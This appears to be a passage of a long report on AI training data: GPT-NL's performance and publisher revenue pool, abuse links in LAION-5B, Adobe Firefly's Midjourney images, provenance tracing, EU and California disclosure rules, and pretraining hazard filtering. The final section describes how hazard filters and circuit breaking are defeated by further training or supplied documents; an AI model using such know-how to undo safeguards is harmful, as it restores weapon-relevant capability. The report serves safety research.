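The project team argues that these tests measure the wrong thing. Van Oort and colleagues see a language model as most useful when it interprets information from a source that people can verify, rather than when it recalls facts. GPT-NL is intended for summarising, simplifying, and answering questions from supplied documents (retrieval-augmented generation). Saskia Lensink, the product manager, says in TNO's report that the model already summarises better than older models such as "ChatGPT-3", and that it needn't equal the best in the world to be useful.

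This is a good answer to the MMLU score, since a civil servant who wants a letter about housing benefit simplified doesn't need a model that knows chemistry. It is a weaker answer to the other scores, because two of Rijgersberg's four tests are close to the intended tasks. Apertus was well ahead on reading comprehension, where the model finds the answer in a passage. GPT-NL scored 61 on summarising, which Keller describes as the practical floor, roughly what a small model gets if it can't summarise Dutch well. Lensink's claim could still be true, since Rijgersberg's comparison doesn't rule out GPT-NL beating one of the three other models.

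De Oliveira Filho and colleagues also tested an unfinished version on long documents. It reliably found a single planted sentence in the simpler tests but had trouble answering questions from the text. On one question-answering test with documents of about 4,000 tokens, it scored 52 per cent, against 77 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.1. Across all 13 long-document tests, it averaged 80 per cent at that length and 70 per cent at 16,000 tokens, while Llama averaged 95 and 92. These results are more worrying for the project than the MMLU score, because the model is supposed to work from documents.

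The second part of the defence is that the scores predate the model's fine-tuning on instructions. They do, and Keller calls them provisional. But the Apertus-8B model in his comparison was also untuned, so tuning can't explain the gap between the two models. Rijgersberg adds that tuning usually improves such scores only a little.

The team's first tuning experiments, also on an unfinished version of GPT-NL, gave mixed results. On a test set drawn from the same sources as the tuning data, GPT-NL came close to OLMo 2, an open American model with 32 billion parameters that the team had tuned on the same examples. OLMo 2 was pretrained on about six times as much text, so good tuning examples may make up for much of the missing web text on the tasks GPT-NL is meant to do. On EuroEval, however, the tuned versions still did poorly in many categories, particularly knowledge and reasoning. The team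 also failed to reproduce the expected results for OLMo 2 with that model's original tuning data, and concluded that it had to resolve this before trusting the experiments.

### Half of the licence revenue

Other countries ask most about GPT-NL's agreement with NDP Nieuwsmedia, the trade association of Dutch commercial news publishers. TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025) presented the agreement as a precedent for ethical AI that also strengthens journalism. The agreement covers decades of archives from national newspapers and from outlets such as NU.nl, RTL Nieuws and the radio station BNR. Other partners signed up too, and the training data includes web pages from the telecoms company KPN.

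The publishers get nothing upfront. Half of the net revenue from licensing the model goes into a common pool, which is divided among contributors by a formula based on usage. The project publishes the terms, which are the same for every contributor.

The value of this revenue share depends almost entirely on sales. If GPT-NL earned one million euros a year in net licence revenue, the contributors would share 500,000 euros for about 25 billion tokens. Split evenly, that would be two cents a year for an article of 1,000 tokens. Keller doubts that the model will sell and says the publishers may end up with 50 per cent of "next to nothing".

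By mid-2026 there was no public sign that any money had reached them. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) reports that the first customers pay for licensing as well as staff time, so the project may have some licence revenue. But neither TNO's February report nor Keller's June analysis mentions a payout, and the project had not yet set a price for the wider market.

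Keller cites the Dutch authors' union, the Auteursbond, which says it is unclear whether and how journalists will share in any proceeds the publishers receive. The companies that own the archives gave permission, and a reporter who objects to AI training has no separate say in the deal.

Leaving is also harder than planned. The project intended to let contributors withdraw at any time, but it can't retrain the model for every request. When a publisher leaves, the team may either take measures to keep its content out of the model's answers or continue paying it until a new version replaces the model. TNO's report says the project wanted to avoid an arrangement that nobody could ever leave. Publishers get a better deal than programmers got from The Stack, since they can at least be paid while their text stays in the model.

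Keller prefers a levy on the revenue of all commercial models trained on public information, and Open Future campaigns for one. Keller argues that the GPT-NL pool already works much like a levy, except that it collects only from a developer who volunteered. A levy would apply to large companies that would never sign such an agreement, and its proceeds could support libraries and open projects as well as publishers.

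Keller would replace the EU opt-out with a right to payment that owners could not waive, so owners would lose the right to refuse. A newspaper that wanted no part in AI training would be paid, and its articles would be used anyway. That might finance journalism better than GPT-NL can, but it would give up the consent that GPT-NL was set up to obtain.

### The 2026 pilots

In February 2026 the project began testing the model with its first five users. Each pilot lasts three to six months, and the model runs on the organisation's own equipment or under its control.

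| Pilot | GPT-NL's task | What the team compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Gem, a chatbot used by nearly 30 municipalities | Answer residents' questions | Models now in use |
| HIP, a writing assistant for civil servants | Make official letters easier to understand | The best model HIP now uses |
| The Interior Ministry's digital assistant | Answer questions from the government website Overheid.nl | The current commercial model |
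| NFI | Sort forensic evidence, after further training on such data | The NFI's current models |
| TNO | Work with confidential documents on its own servers | Not yet decided in February |

As Computer Weekly points out, none of the five came from the open market. The Interior Ministry finances the first three, and the other two are the project's own partners. All five may be more patient with a weak model than a bank would be. Four of the pilots, however, compare GPT-NL with a model already doing the same job, which is better evidence of usefulness than a test translated into Dutch.

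Users have reported little in public. The pilot descriptions cover what each pilot will test but include no results, and Keller wrote in June that nobody with access had described the model's performance on the record. This secrecy leaves supporters with little evidence to answer critics who dismiss the model. Other public bodies would learn more from a civil servant's assessment of 50 rewritten letters than from the project's remarks about summarising.

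More organisations have joined since. The national library, which had already supplied out-of-copyright books and other texts, began studying possible uses in June, according to *KB Becomes Launching Partner of GPT-NL* (2026), a notice from CENL, the association of Europe's national libraries. In November, TNO announced a newsroom test with the publisher DPG Media to find out whether the model can help journalists without compromising their tone of voice, professional standards and editorial independence.

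## What outsiders can check

GPT-NL publishes the council minutes and old books in its training data but keeps the newspaper archives private. A reader can search the public part for a particular document but has to trust the project about the rest. Other developers publish anything from the whole corpus to a one-sentence assurance, so what outsiders can check varies widely.

| What the developer publishes | Find a work | Trace an answer to its source | Rerun a filter | Find harmful material |
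|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole corpus | Yes | Matching text only | If the rejected text is public too | Yes |
| A list of links | Yes, by address | Only while the links work | Partly | Only while the links work |
| A search tool | Yes | Matching text only | No | Only by guessing what to search for |
| A summary of sources | Only if it names the site | No | No | No |
| A general claim | No | No | No | No |

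Outsiders need the text that a developer's filter rejected to rerun it with different settings. GPT-NL's published C5 data includes the pages that the project rejected, so anyone can apply a looser licence rule to them.

If a training corpus is public, owners who ask for their work to be removed can search the next release to confirm that it is gone. Their right to removal depends on the law or the developer's policy, as with removal requests for The Stack, and not on whether the corpus is public.

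### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a dataset that developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. According to LAION (2023), it has more than 5.85 billion entries, drawn from Common Crawl, and contains only links to images on the public web.

In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) showed that some of these links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). David Thiel was chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group. His team found more than 3,000 suspected instances, and outside parties confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024).

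LAION took its datasets offline as a precaution, and on 30 August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. LAION (2024) says it worked with the Stanford group and two child-protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and checked the dataset against lists of links and image hashes. A hash is a fingerprint computed from an image, which lets software recognise a known abuse image without anybody looking at it. The check removed 2,236 links, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*. That is more than twice the number Stanford had confirmed but fewer than it had suspected.

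The hashes match only images that investigators have already catalogued, so new or unreported material could remain. The cleaned version does not change old copies of the dataset or models already trained on it. An open list of links to abuse images can also help people find those images, which is one reason hazardous data may need a different kind of record.

The problem could have come to light earlier. Thiel followed up a tip from the AI researcher Alex Champandard, who had noticed a complaint posted on Hugging Face in August 2022 about an entry that seemed to describe paedophilia. According to the AI Incident Database, one of the dataset's engineers replied in March 2023 that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway. The Stanford report came sixteen months after the complaint. The dataset was open to anyone during that time, but checking it required skill and legal standing.

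Outsiders could also examine how LAION chose its images. It kept an image and its caption only if a model scored them as a close enough match. Knowing Machines, a research project on training data, found that raising the minimum score by 0.01 would have removed about 937 million pairs, or 16 per cent of the dataset. Outsiders could not have made this calculation for a dataset that a company kept private.

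### What Adobe left out about Firefly

Adobe released its image generator Firefly in 2023 as a "commercially safe" alternative to tools such as Midjourney, whose makers had scraped pictures from the web. The company said it had trained Firefly mainly on Adobe Stock, its library of hundreds of millions of licensed images.

On 12 April 2024, Bloomberg's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* reported that some of Firefly's training images came from AI tools, including Midjourney. The evidence was statements in Adobe's own online discussion group on Discord, according to The Decoder's *Adobe trained its AI image generator on Midjourney images, but it's complicated*. Adobe responded that AI images made up about 5 per cent of the training data, as Shibu reports in *Adobe's Firefly Image Generator Was Partially Trained on AI Images From Midjourney*. Adobe had paid bonuses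 to stock contributors whose work was used in training, including those who submitted AI images.

Adobe said in its defence that every stock image, AI-made or not, goes through moderation to keep out trademarks, recognisable characters and references to artists' names, according to Tom's Guide's *Adobe Firefly used thousands of Midjourney images in training*. The Harvard law professor Rebecca Tushnet, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* (2024), said the AI images probably didn't make Firefly less safe commercially, and that Adobe needn't disclose its training data as long as it doesn't mislead consumers. But she thought the images undermined the idea that Firefly was different from its competitors.

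Adobe had a licence for the AI-generated images because contributors had submitted them to its library. But some came from a model trained on scraped pictures, which raises the same dispute about consent as the synthetic text in MixtureVitae. Adobe hadn't told its customers about the AI-generated images, so they couldn't judge the issue for themselves.

The LAION-5B and Firefly incidents differ in how the problems came out and who could confirm the repair. Outsiders found the images in LAION-5B, other organisations confirmed them, and anyone could compare the old list with the new one. With Firefly, the public depended on a reporter and some Discord posts, and the 5 per cent figure is Adobe's own. The incidents don't show that open datasets are cleaner, since LAION-5B's contents were far worse than Firefly's. But because outsiders can find problems in open datasets more easily, a count of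 scandals would make those datasets look worse than closed ones even if their contents were identical.

Even an auditor with full access to Adobe's files might not have been able to tell how many images came from Midjourney. Contributors had to mark work as AI-made but didn't have to name the tool, according to MarketBeat (2024). Adobe would have had to ask for the tool's name when it accepted the images.

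### Tracing an answer to the training text

If a corpus is public, outsiders can also compare a model's answers with it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. The tool searches the full training data of the largest OLMo 2 model, 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, including the text used after pretraining. The institute didn't restrict this data to openly licensed text, so a corpus can be easy to inspect without being licensed.

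The tool works in five steps:

1. It finds every passage of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and keeps the longest version of each. A passage can't run past the end of a sentence or line.
2. It keeps the most distinctive passages, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It fetches up to ten documents containing each passage. If there are more, it picks ten at random.
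4. It merges overlapping passages and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents by how many words they share with the question and answer, giving rare words more weight.

Searching trillions of tokens for every possible passage would be too slow, so the tool uses an index called a suffix array. The index is equivalent to listing the corpus once from every starting token to the end, then sorting the list alphabetically. To find the longest match that starts at an answer's tenth word, the tool looks up where the text from that word onward would fall in the sorted list. One of the two neighbouring entries must begin with the longest match, so the tool needs only one search per starting point. The average answer, 458 tokens long, took 4.46 seconds to trace.

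To measure how distinctive a passage is, the tool multiplies together how common its tokens are:

```
score of a passage = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × ... × p(token n)
p(token) = that token's share of all tokens in the training data
```

Longer or rarer passages get lower scores. If each of five tokens makes up a hundredth of the corpus, the score is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. Replacing one of them with a name that makes up a millionth of the corpus lowers the score by a factor of ten thousand, so the tool would be more likely to keep the passage with the name.

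In one example, the model wrote that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool found the same words in the training data. The user could follow a link to the original web page and judge whether it was reliable. In another, the tool found a line from the model's Tolkien-style story in fan fiction about hobbits.

The documents are often only loosely related to the answer. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each document's relevance from 0 to 3, after finding that its ratings mostly agreed with a human expert's. With the final settings, the top document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50.

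### Why a match does not show cause

Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document isn't necessarily the cause of an answer, or evidence that the answer is true. To find out what a document contributed, a developer would have to train the model again without it:

```
effect of document d on answer a
  = P(a, after training on the whole corpus)
  − P(a, after training on the corpus without d)
```

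If a hundred pages give the date of the Space Needle, removing any one of them would have almost no effect, even though together they taught the model the date. OLMoTrace would show ten of the pages, and a reader might easily credit those ten with teaching it. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a page without retraining the model, but they need too much computing to run on trillions of tokens.

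Exact matching also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after renaming its variables and functions. Renaming breaks the match into short fragments that appear in many files. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower on a 100-point measure of how highly each method ranked the true source.

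OLMoTrace has a serious weakness as a tool for checking licences. Coding assistants routinely rename variables to fit the user's program, so a programmer could see their function reproduced with new names and get no match. A match is good evidence that the text was in the corpus, but the lack of one is weak evidence that the model didn't learn from it.

### What the EU requires developers to publish

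Most developers don't publish their training data, but Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of it. This applies to open models too. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published on 24 July 2025, contains the form providers must fill in.

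| Source of the data | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Name and link |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, video or audio |
| Other private datasets | Names if already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| The provider's own web crawl | Crawler names, behaviour, dates, types of site, and the top 10 per cent of domains by volume |
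| Users' data | Whether the provider used it, and from which services |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it |

Providers report the amount of text on the form only by ticking one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. MixtureVitae, with 211 billion tokens, and Common Corpus, with 2 trillion, would both fall in the middle range. Providers don't have to state what share of the data came from each source.

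The list of domains is the most useful part for website owners, but it would leave many of them out. A company that took text from two million domains would list only the 200,000 that supplied the most text. A local newspaper ranked 300,000th would have to ask the company whether its text was used, and the Commission only recommends that companies answer. Small companies need list only 5 per cent of their domains or 1,000, whichever is fewer.

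The list can omit even large sites, because it covers only what the provider crawled or had others crawl on its behalf. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a provider that relies on it can name it without listing any domains.

The form requires the least detail about licensed data, because the Commission reasons that rightsholders already know about their own contracts. This overlooks people who aren't party to the contracts, such as the reporters whose newspapers licensed their work to GPT-NL. The form would also have done little to reveal the synthetic images in Firefly's training data. Its synthetic-data section covers material made by or for the provider, but independent contributors made those images and submitted them to Adobe Stock. Adobe could probably have reported them simply as licensed images.

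### Enforcement

The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, couldn't enforce it until a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market by 2 August 2025. A company that fails to comply can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

In the first months, many large developers did little to comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 that November, both with very brief training data descriptions that fell far short of what the form requires, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. Tech Policy Press suggested that companies were taking advantage of the gap between the duty and its enforcement.

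On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The Commission asked more than 30 companies, including some that hadn't published a summary, how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission can fine companies that don't reply to a repeated request.

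The Office can check whether a company has filled in the form correctly, but the Commission's notice says the Office won't check whether the company used specific works. A summary could therefore satisfy the Office while leaving out a particular author's books.

### What the 2026 summaries contain

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz could find only four published summaries of training content, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). None came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The team scored all five documents on 242 points. Phi-4's scored lowest, partly because Microsoft answered a question about using public data by saying that it follows privacy law.

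The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin continued the count of summaries. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* had found 80 by early December and graded 64 of them. It also listed 46 models that the lab thought should have a summary but didn't.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias 1.0 | A | A+ |
| Apertus | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | B+ | A+ |
| Adobe Firefly | C+ | B+ |
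| Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Midjourney's models | D | D+ |

The grades are a little harsh on companies that do only what the law requires, because the lab counts optional fields as mandatory. The lab also grades how well a company completed the form without testing whether the answers are true. Bria AI gets a high grade partly because the form requires so little information about licensed data, and outsiders still can't check its claim that it trained its image model only on such data.

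OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is an example of a C+ disclosure. It gives the size of the training data as more than 10 trillion tokens and names one public dataset, Common Crawl, without saying which of its more than 100 snapshots OpenAI used. The form asks for a list of domains, but OpenAI describes types of site, such as legal resources and document-sharing services. On whether it has licensing agreements with rightsholders, OpenAI left both "yes" and "no" unticked, added a third box, "Other", and wrote about broad partnerships.

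In the summary, OpenAI names GPTBot as its crawler and says it respects robots.txt files that block GPTBot. It also names three earlier GPT models as sources of synthetic data and says it may train on people's use of ChatGPT. It gives the dates of its web data as roughly March 2013 to May 2026. Since OpenAI was founded in December 2015, either the earliest data came from someone else's crawl or the dates refer to when the pages first appeared. OpenAI doesn't explain which, so a site owner can't tell how old the copies are or whether a later block would have kept them out.

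In August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most mentioned Common Crawl without giving a version. The summaries were hard to find, and the lab came across some only by accident.

### The copyright chapter of the EU code

The EU also published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign its copyright chapter agree to keep a copyright policy, avoid piracy sites, and obey robots.txt and other suitable opt-outs. They also agree to reduce the risk of infringing output and give rightsholders a contact for complaints.

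Major copyright holders said an earlier draft of the chapter "sets the bar so low as to provide no meaningful assistance" to authors and performers whose work crawlers collect, according to Fortune (2025). The chapter still lets outsiders check very little. Website owners can look in their server logs to see whether a named crawler ignored a block, but they can't see whether a company got the same pages through Common Crawl or from a site that had copied them. The template encourages companies to publish a summary of their copyright policy but doesn't require them to publish the policy itself.

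### California's law and private certification

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists what the summary covers, including sources, the number of data points, whether the data includes copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. Shen and colleagues class these disclosures as description, which is easier to provide than access to the data but much harder to verify.

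The first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic were broad and general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI sued in December 2025 to block the California law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and compels speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. xAI has since published EU summaries for two Grok models, so it can evidently write such a document without revealing much.

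In certification, a third party reviews information that the developer keeps private. Fairly Trained, a non-profit founded by the composer and former AI executive Ed Newton-Rex, has certified models since 2024. Developers describe in writing where their data came from and what rights they have to it. Fairly Trained accepts licensed, openly licensed, public-domain and developer-owned material, but not data used on the basis of fair use. Bria was among the first companies it certified, and the KL3M models were the first language models it certified.

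Certification is useful to a customer who wants assurance without reading contracts. However, the certifier reviews documents and doesn't watch the training run, so a developer could leave a dataset out of them. The certifier would also struggle with a case like Firefly's, where the company hadn't asked which tools its contributors used.

### Checking a disclosure against the model

Outsiders can question a model, but its answers rarely settle what its developer trained it on. Shen and colleagues explain that a model can memorise a text without ever repeating it, and that the same text often appears in several sources. The answers also can't establish whether a writer consented or what the developer paid.

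A disclosure can be tested for precision and recall. Precision is the share of the listed datasets that the developer actually used, and recall is the share of the datasets it used that it listed. If a company used 12 datasets and disclosed ten of them, precision would be 100 per cent and recall 83 per cent.

Outsiders can test whether the listed data was used in training (precision) much more easily than whether the list is complete (recall). If the company shares samples, researchers can check whether the model predicts them better than similar text it wasn't trained on. To test recall, outsiders would first have to guess which datasets are missing.

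A public corpus only partly shows what a model was trained on. Nothing in the Common Pile's files proves that the Comma models were trained on no other text. Someone could repeat the training from the published recipe and compare the results, but that would be far too expensive for a model the size of Apertus. Publishing the data still makes a false claim riskier, because outsiders can look for model outputs that the corpus doesn't explain.

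### Objections from developers and rightsholders

Developers say that detailed disclosure gives away trade secrets. The concern has some basis, because the choice of dataset alone moved scores by up to 17 points in the shared-recipe comparison. But much of that value lies in how developers filter and mix the data, and the EU form requires little information about either. A list of websites would reveal much less than a description of those methods. The Commission had already reduced its demands to protect trade secrets, and Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes it for replacing the precise figures the group wanted with broad ranges.

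Disclosure also makes lawsuits more likely. Rightsholders forced the withdrawal of the Pile and Books3, whose contents anyone could see, while companies that kept their training data secret were harder to challenge. AI Accountability Lab notes that Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 over alleged scraping of its users' comments, yet Anthropic's summaries list no scraped domains.

The risk of lawsuits is a weak objection to the EU disclosure duty, since the law's stated purpose includes helping rightsholders enforce their rights. It is a fair complaint about uneven enforcement, though. If only the candid companies publish their domains, they will be the ones sued, and the others will learn not to publish theirs. That is a reason to fine companies that omit the list.

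Rightsholders object that the summaries contain too little information. A novelist can learn that a company used "general web content" and still not know whether it used her novel. Shen and colleagues argue that this is a mismatch between what a disclosure rule is meant to achieve and what it makes companies disclose, and that publishing information doesn't by itself change what companies do.

Membership access lets someone submit a document and learn whether it is in the training corpus. The tool "Am I in The Stack" already does this for code repositories. A company could offer the same service without publishing its data, though results for short or widely quoted passages would be unclear. Users would still need to trust the company's search tool unless an auditor with access to the full corpus had tested it.

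Neither the EU form nor California's law requires such a tool. A copyright owner in the EU can ask a court to order disclosure, but usually only as part of an infringement case, which is hard to bring without knowing what is in the training data.

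## Removing hazardous text before training

Developers also drop documents because of what a model might learn from them. A hazard filter removes text that could help someone make a weapon, for example, on the theory that a model can't pass on what it never learned. Before pretraining starts, software checks each document and discards those that fail, much as a licence filter does. A licence filter can use the licences that owners declare, however unreliably, but nobody labels pages as hazardous, so the developer has to infer that from the text.

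Filtering matters most for open-weight models. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw it or monitor its use, and a few hundred steps of further training can often undo safeguards added after pretraining. Developers have sometimes cited hazard filtering as a reason that releasing a model's weights is acceptable, according to *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

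### A word list and a classifier

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a hazard filter in enough detail for others to reproduce it. The team came mainly from AISI and EleutherAI, which also led the Common Pile. They targeted proxy knowledge, published biology that is fairly harmless in itself but close to what someone would need to make a biological weapon. This let them run the test in public without handling dangerous instructions.

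The filter has two stages:

1. Software searches each document for 6,178 specialist terms, which a language model had extracted from about 15,000 papers on the target subjects. It flags any document that contains at least two of them.
2. A small classifier reads each flagged document and estimates how likely it is to contain proxy knowledge. The team had trained it on 198,184 labelled documents.

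The word list needs little computing power and cleared about 92 per cent of the corpus without further checks. Even with the classifier, the filter used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training the model.

In the team's tests, the word list caught 98 per cent of the proxy documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were proxy documents. More than a third of the test documents were on the target subjects, a far higher share than in any web corpus, so the list would be much less precise on real training data.

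The corpus contained 410 million documents. Filtering by the word list alone removed 8.42 per cent of them, or about 35 million. When the team also used the classifier and removed only documents it rated more likely than not to be hazardous, the share fell to 0.94 per cent, or about 4 million.

### What the filtered models didn't learn

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The final stage, covering the last 50 billion tokens, included extra science and instruction text. Models trained on filtered text repeated a little of it to reach 550 billion tokens.

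The proxy test has four options per question, so guessing scores 25 per cent. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original version, so the team dropped the 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The proxy score below averages the two versions, and the general score averages MMLU, PIQA, LAMBADA and HellaSwag.

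| Filter | Proxy score | General score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 56.1 |
| Word list only | 29.9 | 55.5 |
| Word list only, with the classifier added in the final stage | 30.4 | 57.9 |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 30.5 | 57.4 |

The strictest filter removed about two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing on the proxy questions and lowered the general score by half a point. Nearly all of the apparent gain in general score from the other two filters came from LAMBADA, where scores moved by up to seven points. The average score on the other three tests stayed within a point of the unfiltered model's. Filtering therefore does not appear to have measurably harmed general ability in models of this size.

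These models are weak by current standards. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50 per cent on the original proxy test, and the experiment doesn't show how the filter would affect a much stronger model. A stronger model might infer some of the missing facts from the harmless biology left in its training data.

### How long the effect lasted

To test whether the finished models would stay ignorant of the hazardous material, the team trained them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter removes. The filtered models resisted learning the material for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected only by safeguards added after pretraining. Further training on unrelated text did not give them the knowledge.

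Those 305 million tokens are still only about 0.06 per cent of the models' original training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that getting the text is the real obstacle. The proxy papers and questions cost more than $200,000 to put together, and they think truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much such material an attacker would need.

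Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. Filtered models did well on 1,000 questions about biology papers when given the abstracts that contained the answers. Circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its processing of chosen subjects, prevented this. But every combination of defences failed when testers both trained the model further and supplied the abstract.

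O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document with a search tool could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is a good reply for a small model reading a single abstract, but a weaker one for a capable agent that can find, explain and combine many papers.

The result also seems to depend on what the developer wants to remove. Models trained on data filtered for toxic text were not consistently more resistant to further training than unfiltered ones, and were easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge, which comes from a small subset of documents, but not on general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. Experiments with image generators are consistent with this. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that a model trained only on images that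 had passed a safety filter still produced unsafe pictures in 16.6 per cent of cases, and that further training on safe images raised this to 25.3 per cent.

### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic published a similar experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, in the same month, August 2025. Chen, Tucker and colleagues tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They scored every document with a small classifier, removed those above a cut-off and trained a new model from scratch. They drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool, so the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of examples.

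Filtering reduced accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, where guessing would score 25 per cent. The filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter removed about twice that proportion, though the tests and models differed. Scores for general knowledge, natural science, code and prose did not fall significantly. The maths results were too noisy to interpret.

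The experiment also shows how hard it is to know in advance whether a hazard filter works. The team had no labelled examples, so they had a language model write harmful and harmless documents for testing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from a written definition of harm, did best on this test, with an F1 score of 0.96 against 0.94 for the small classifier, but it was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. When the team used it as a second check after the small classifier, the model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than the model trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because real web pages differ too much from the documents they used for testing.

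### When hazardous documents are rare

When hazardous documents are rare, even an accurate classifier flags mostly harmless ones. Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contains 100,000 hazardous ones, and a classifier catches 95 per cent of these but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless documents. It would flag 95,000 hazardous documents and about 10 million harmless ones.

| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
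|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 95,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,094,000 |
| Kept | 5,000 | 989,901,000 | 989,906,000 |

```
share of removed documents that are hazardous
  = 95,000 / (95,000 + 9,999,000)
  = 0.94%
```

The filter removes about 105 harmless documents for every hazardous one. For half the removed documents to be hazardous, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 harmless documents.

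Removing only the documents that two classifiers both flag would discard less harmless text. If the second classifier had the same error rates as the first and their mistakes were unrelated, 47 per cent of the removed documents would be hazardous. But the number of hazardous documents left in the corpus would almost double, from 5,000 to 9,750. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the two classifiers are likely to wrongly flag the same harmless documents.

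A filter's mistakes cluster in subjects close to the hazardous ones, so wrongly removing 10 million documents out of a billion does more harm than losing a random 1 per cent, which would hardly matter. If the corpus had 20 million biology documents and 8 million of the mistakes fell among them, the model would lose 40 per cent of its biology training data. Chen and colleagues saw this pattern, with overly strict filters doing the most damage to chemistry and biology scores.

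One remedy is to remove only part of a document. A long history of a public health laboratory might contain one paragraph of hazardous detail, and a document filter must keep or discard the whole history. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing. A model trained with whole documents filtered out matched an unfiltered model trained with about a 30th of the computing. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering also did less damage to ability in general biology.

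The 5,000 hazardous documents that the classifier misses may matter more than the 10 million false alarms. If 20 documents contain the same dangerous fact and the classifier has a 5 per cent chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 64 per cent. *DETER* (2026), which tests a way of suppressing a subject during pretraining, reports that a classifier tuned for the best balance of errors would have left 15 per cent of the target documents in the corpus. It also cites evidence that a filter's effect shrinks quickly once even a few target documents get through.

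Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can be effective if the developer makes the filter stricter and trains a large enough model, though a stricter filter also removes more harmless text.

### Declared and inferred labels

Hazard labels are harder to check than licence labels. A hazard label depends on the developer's definition of hazardous text, and two careful experts could disagree about whether a paper on vaccine production meets it. A licence label can also be wrong, as the audits of hosting sites showed, but the owner either granted the licence or didn't. The developer can ask the owner, and owners who find a mistake can complain.

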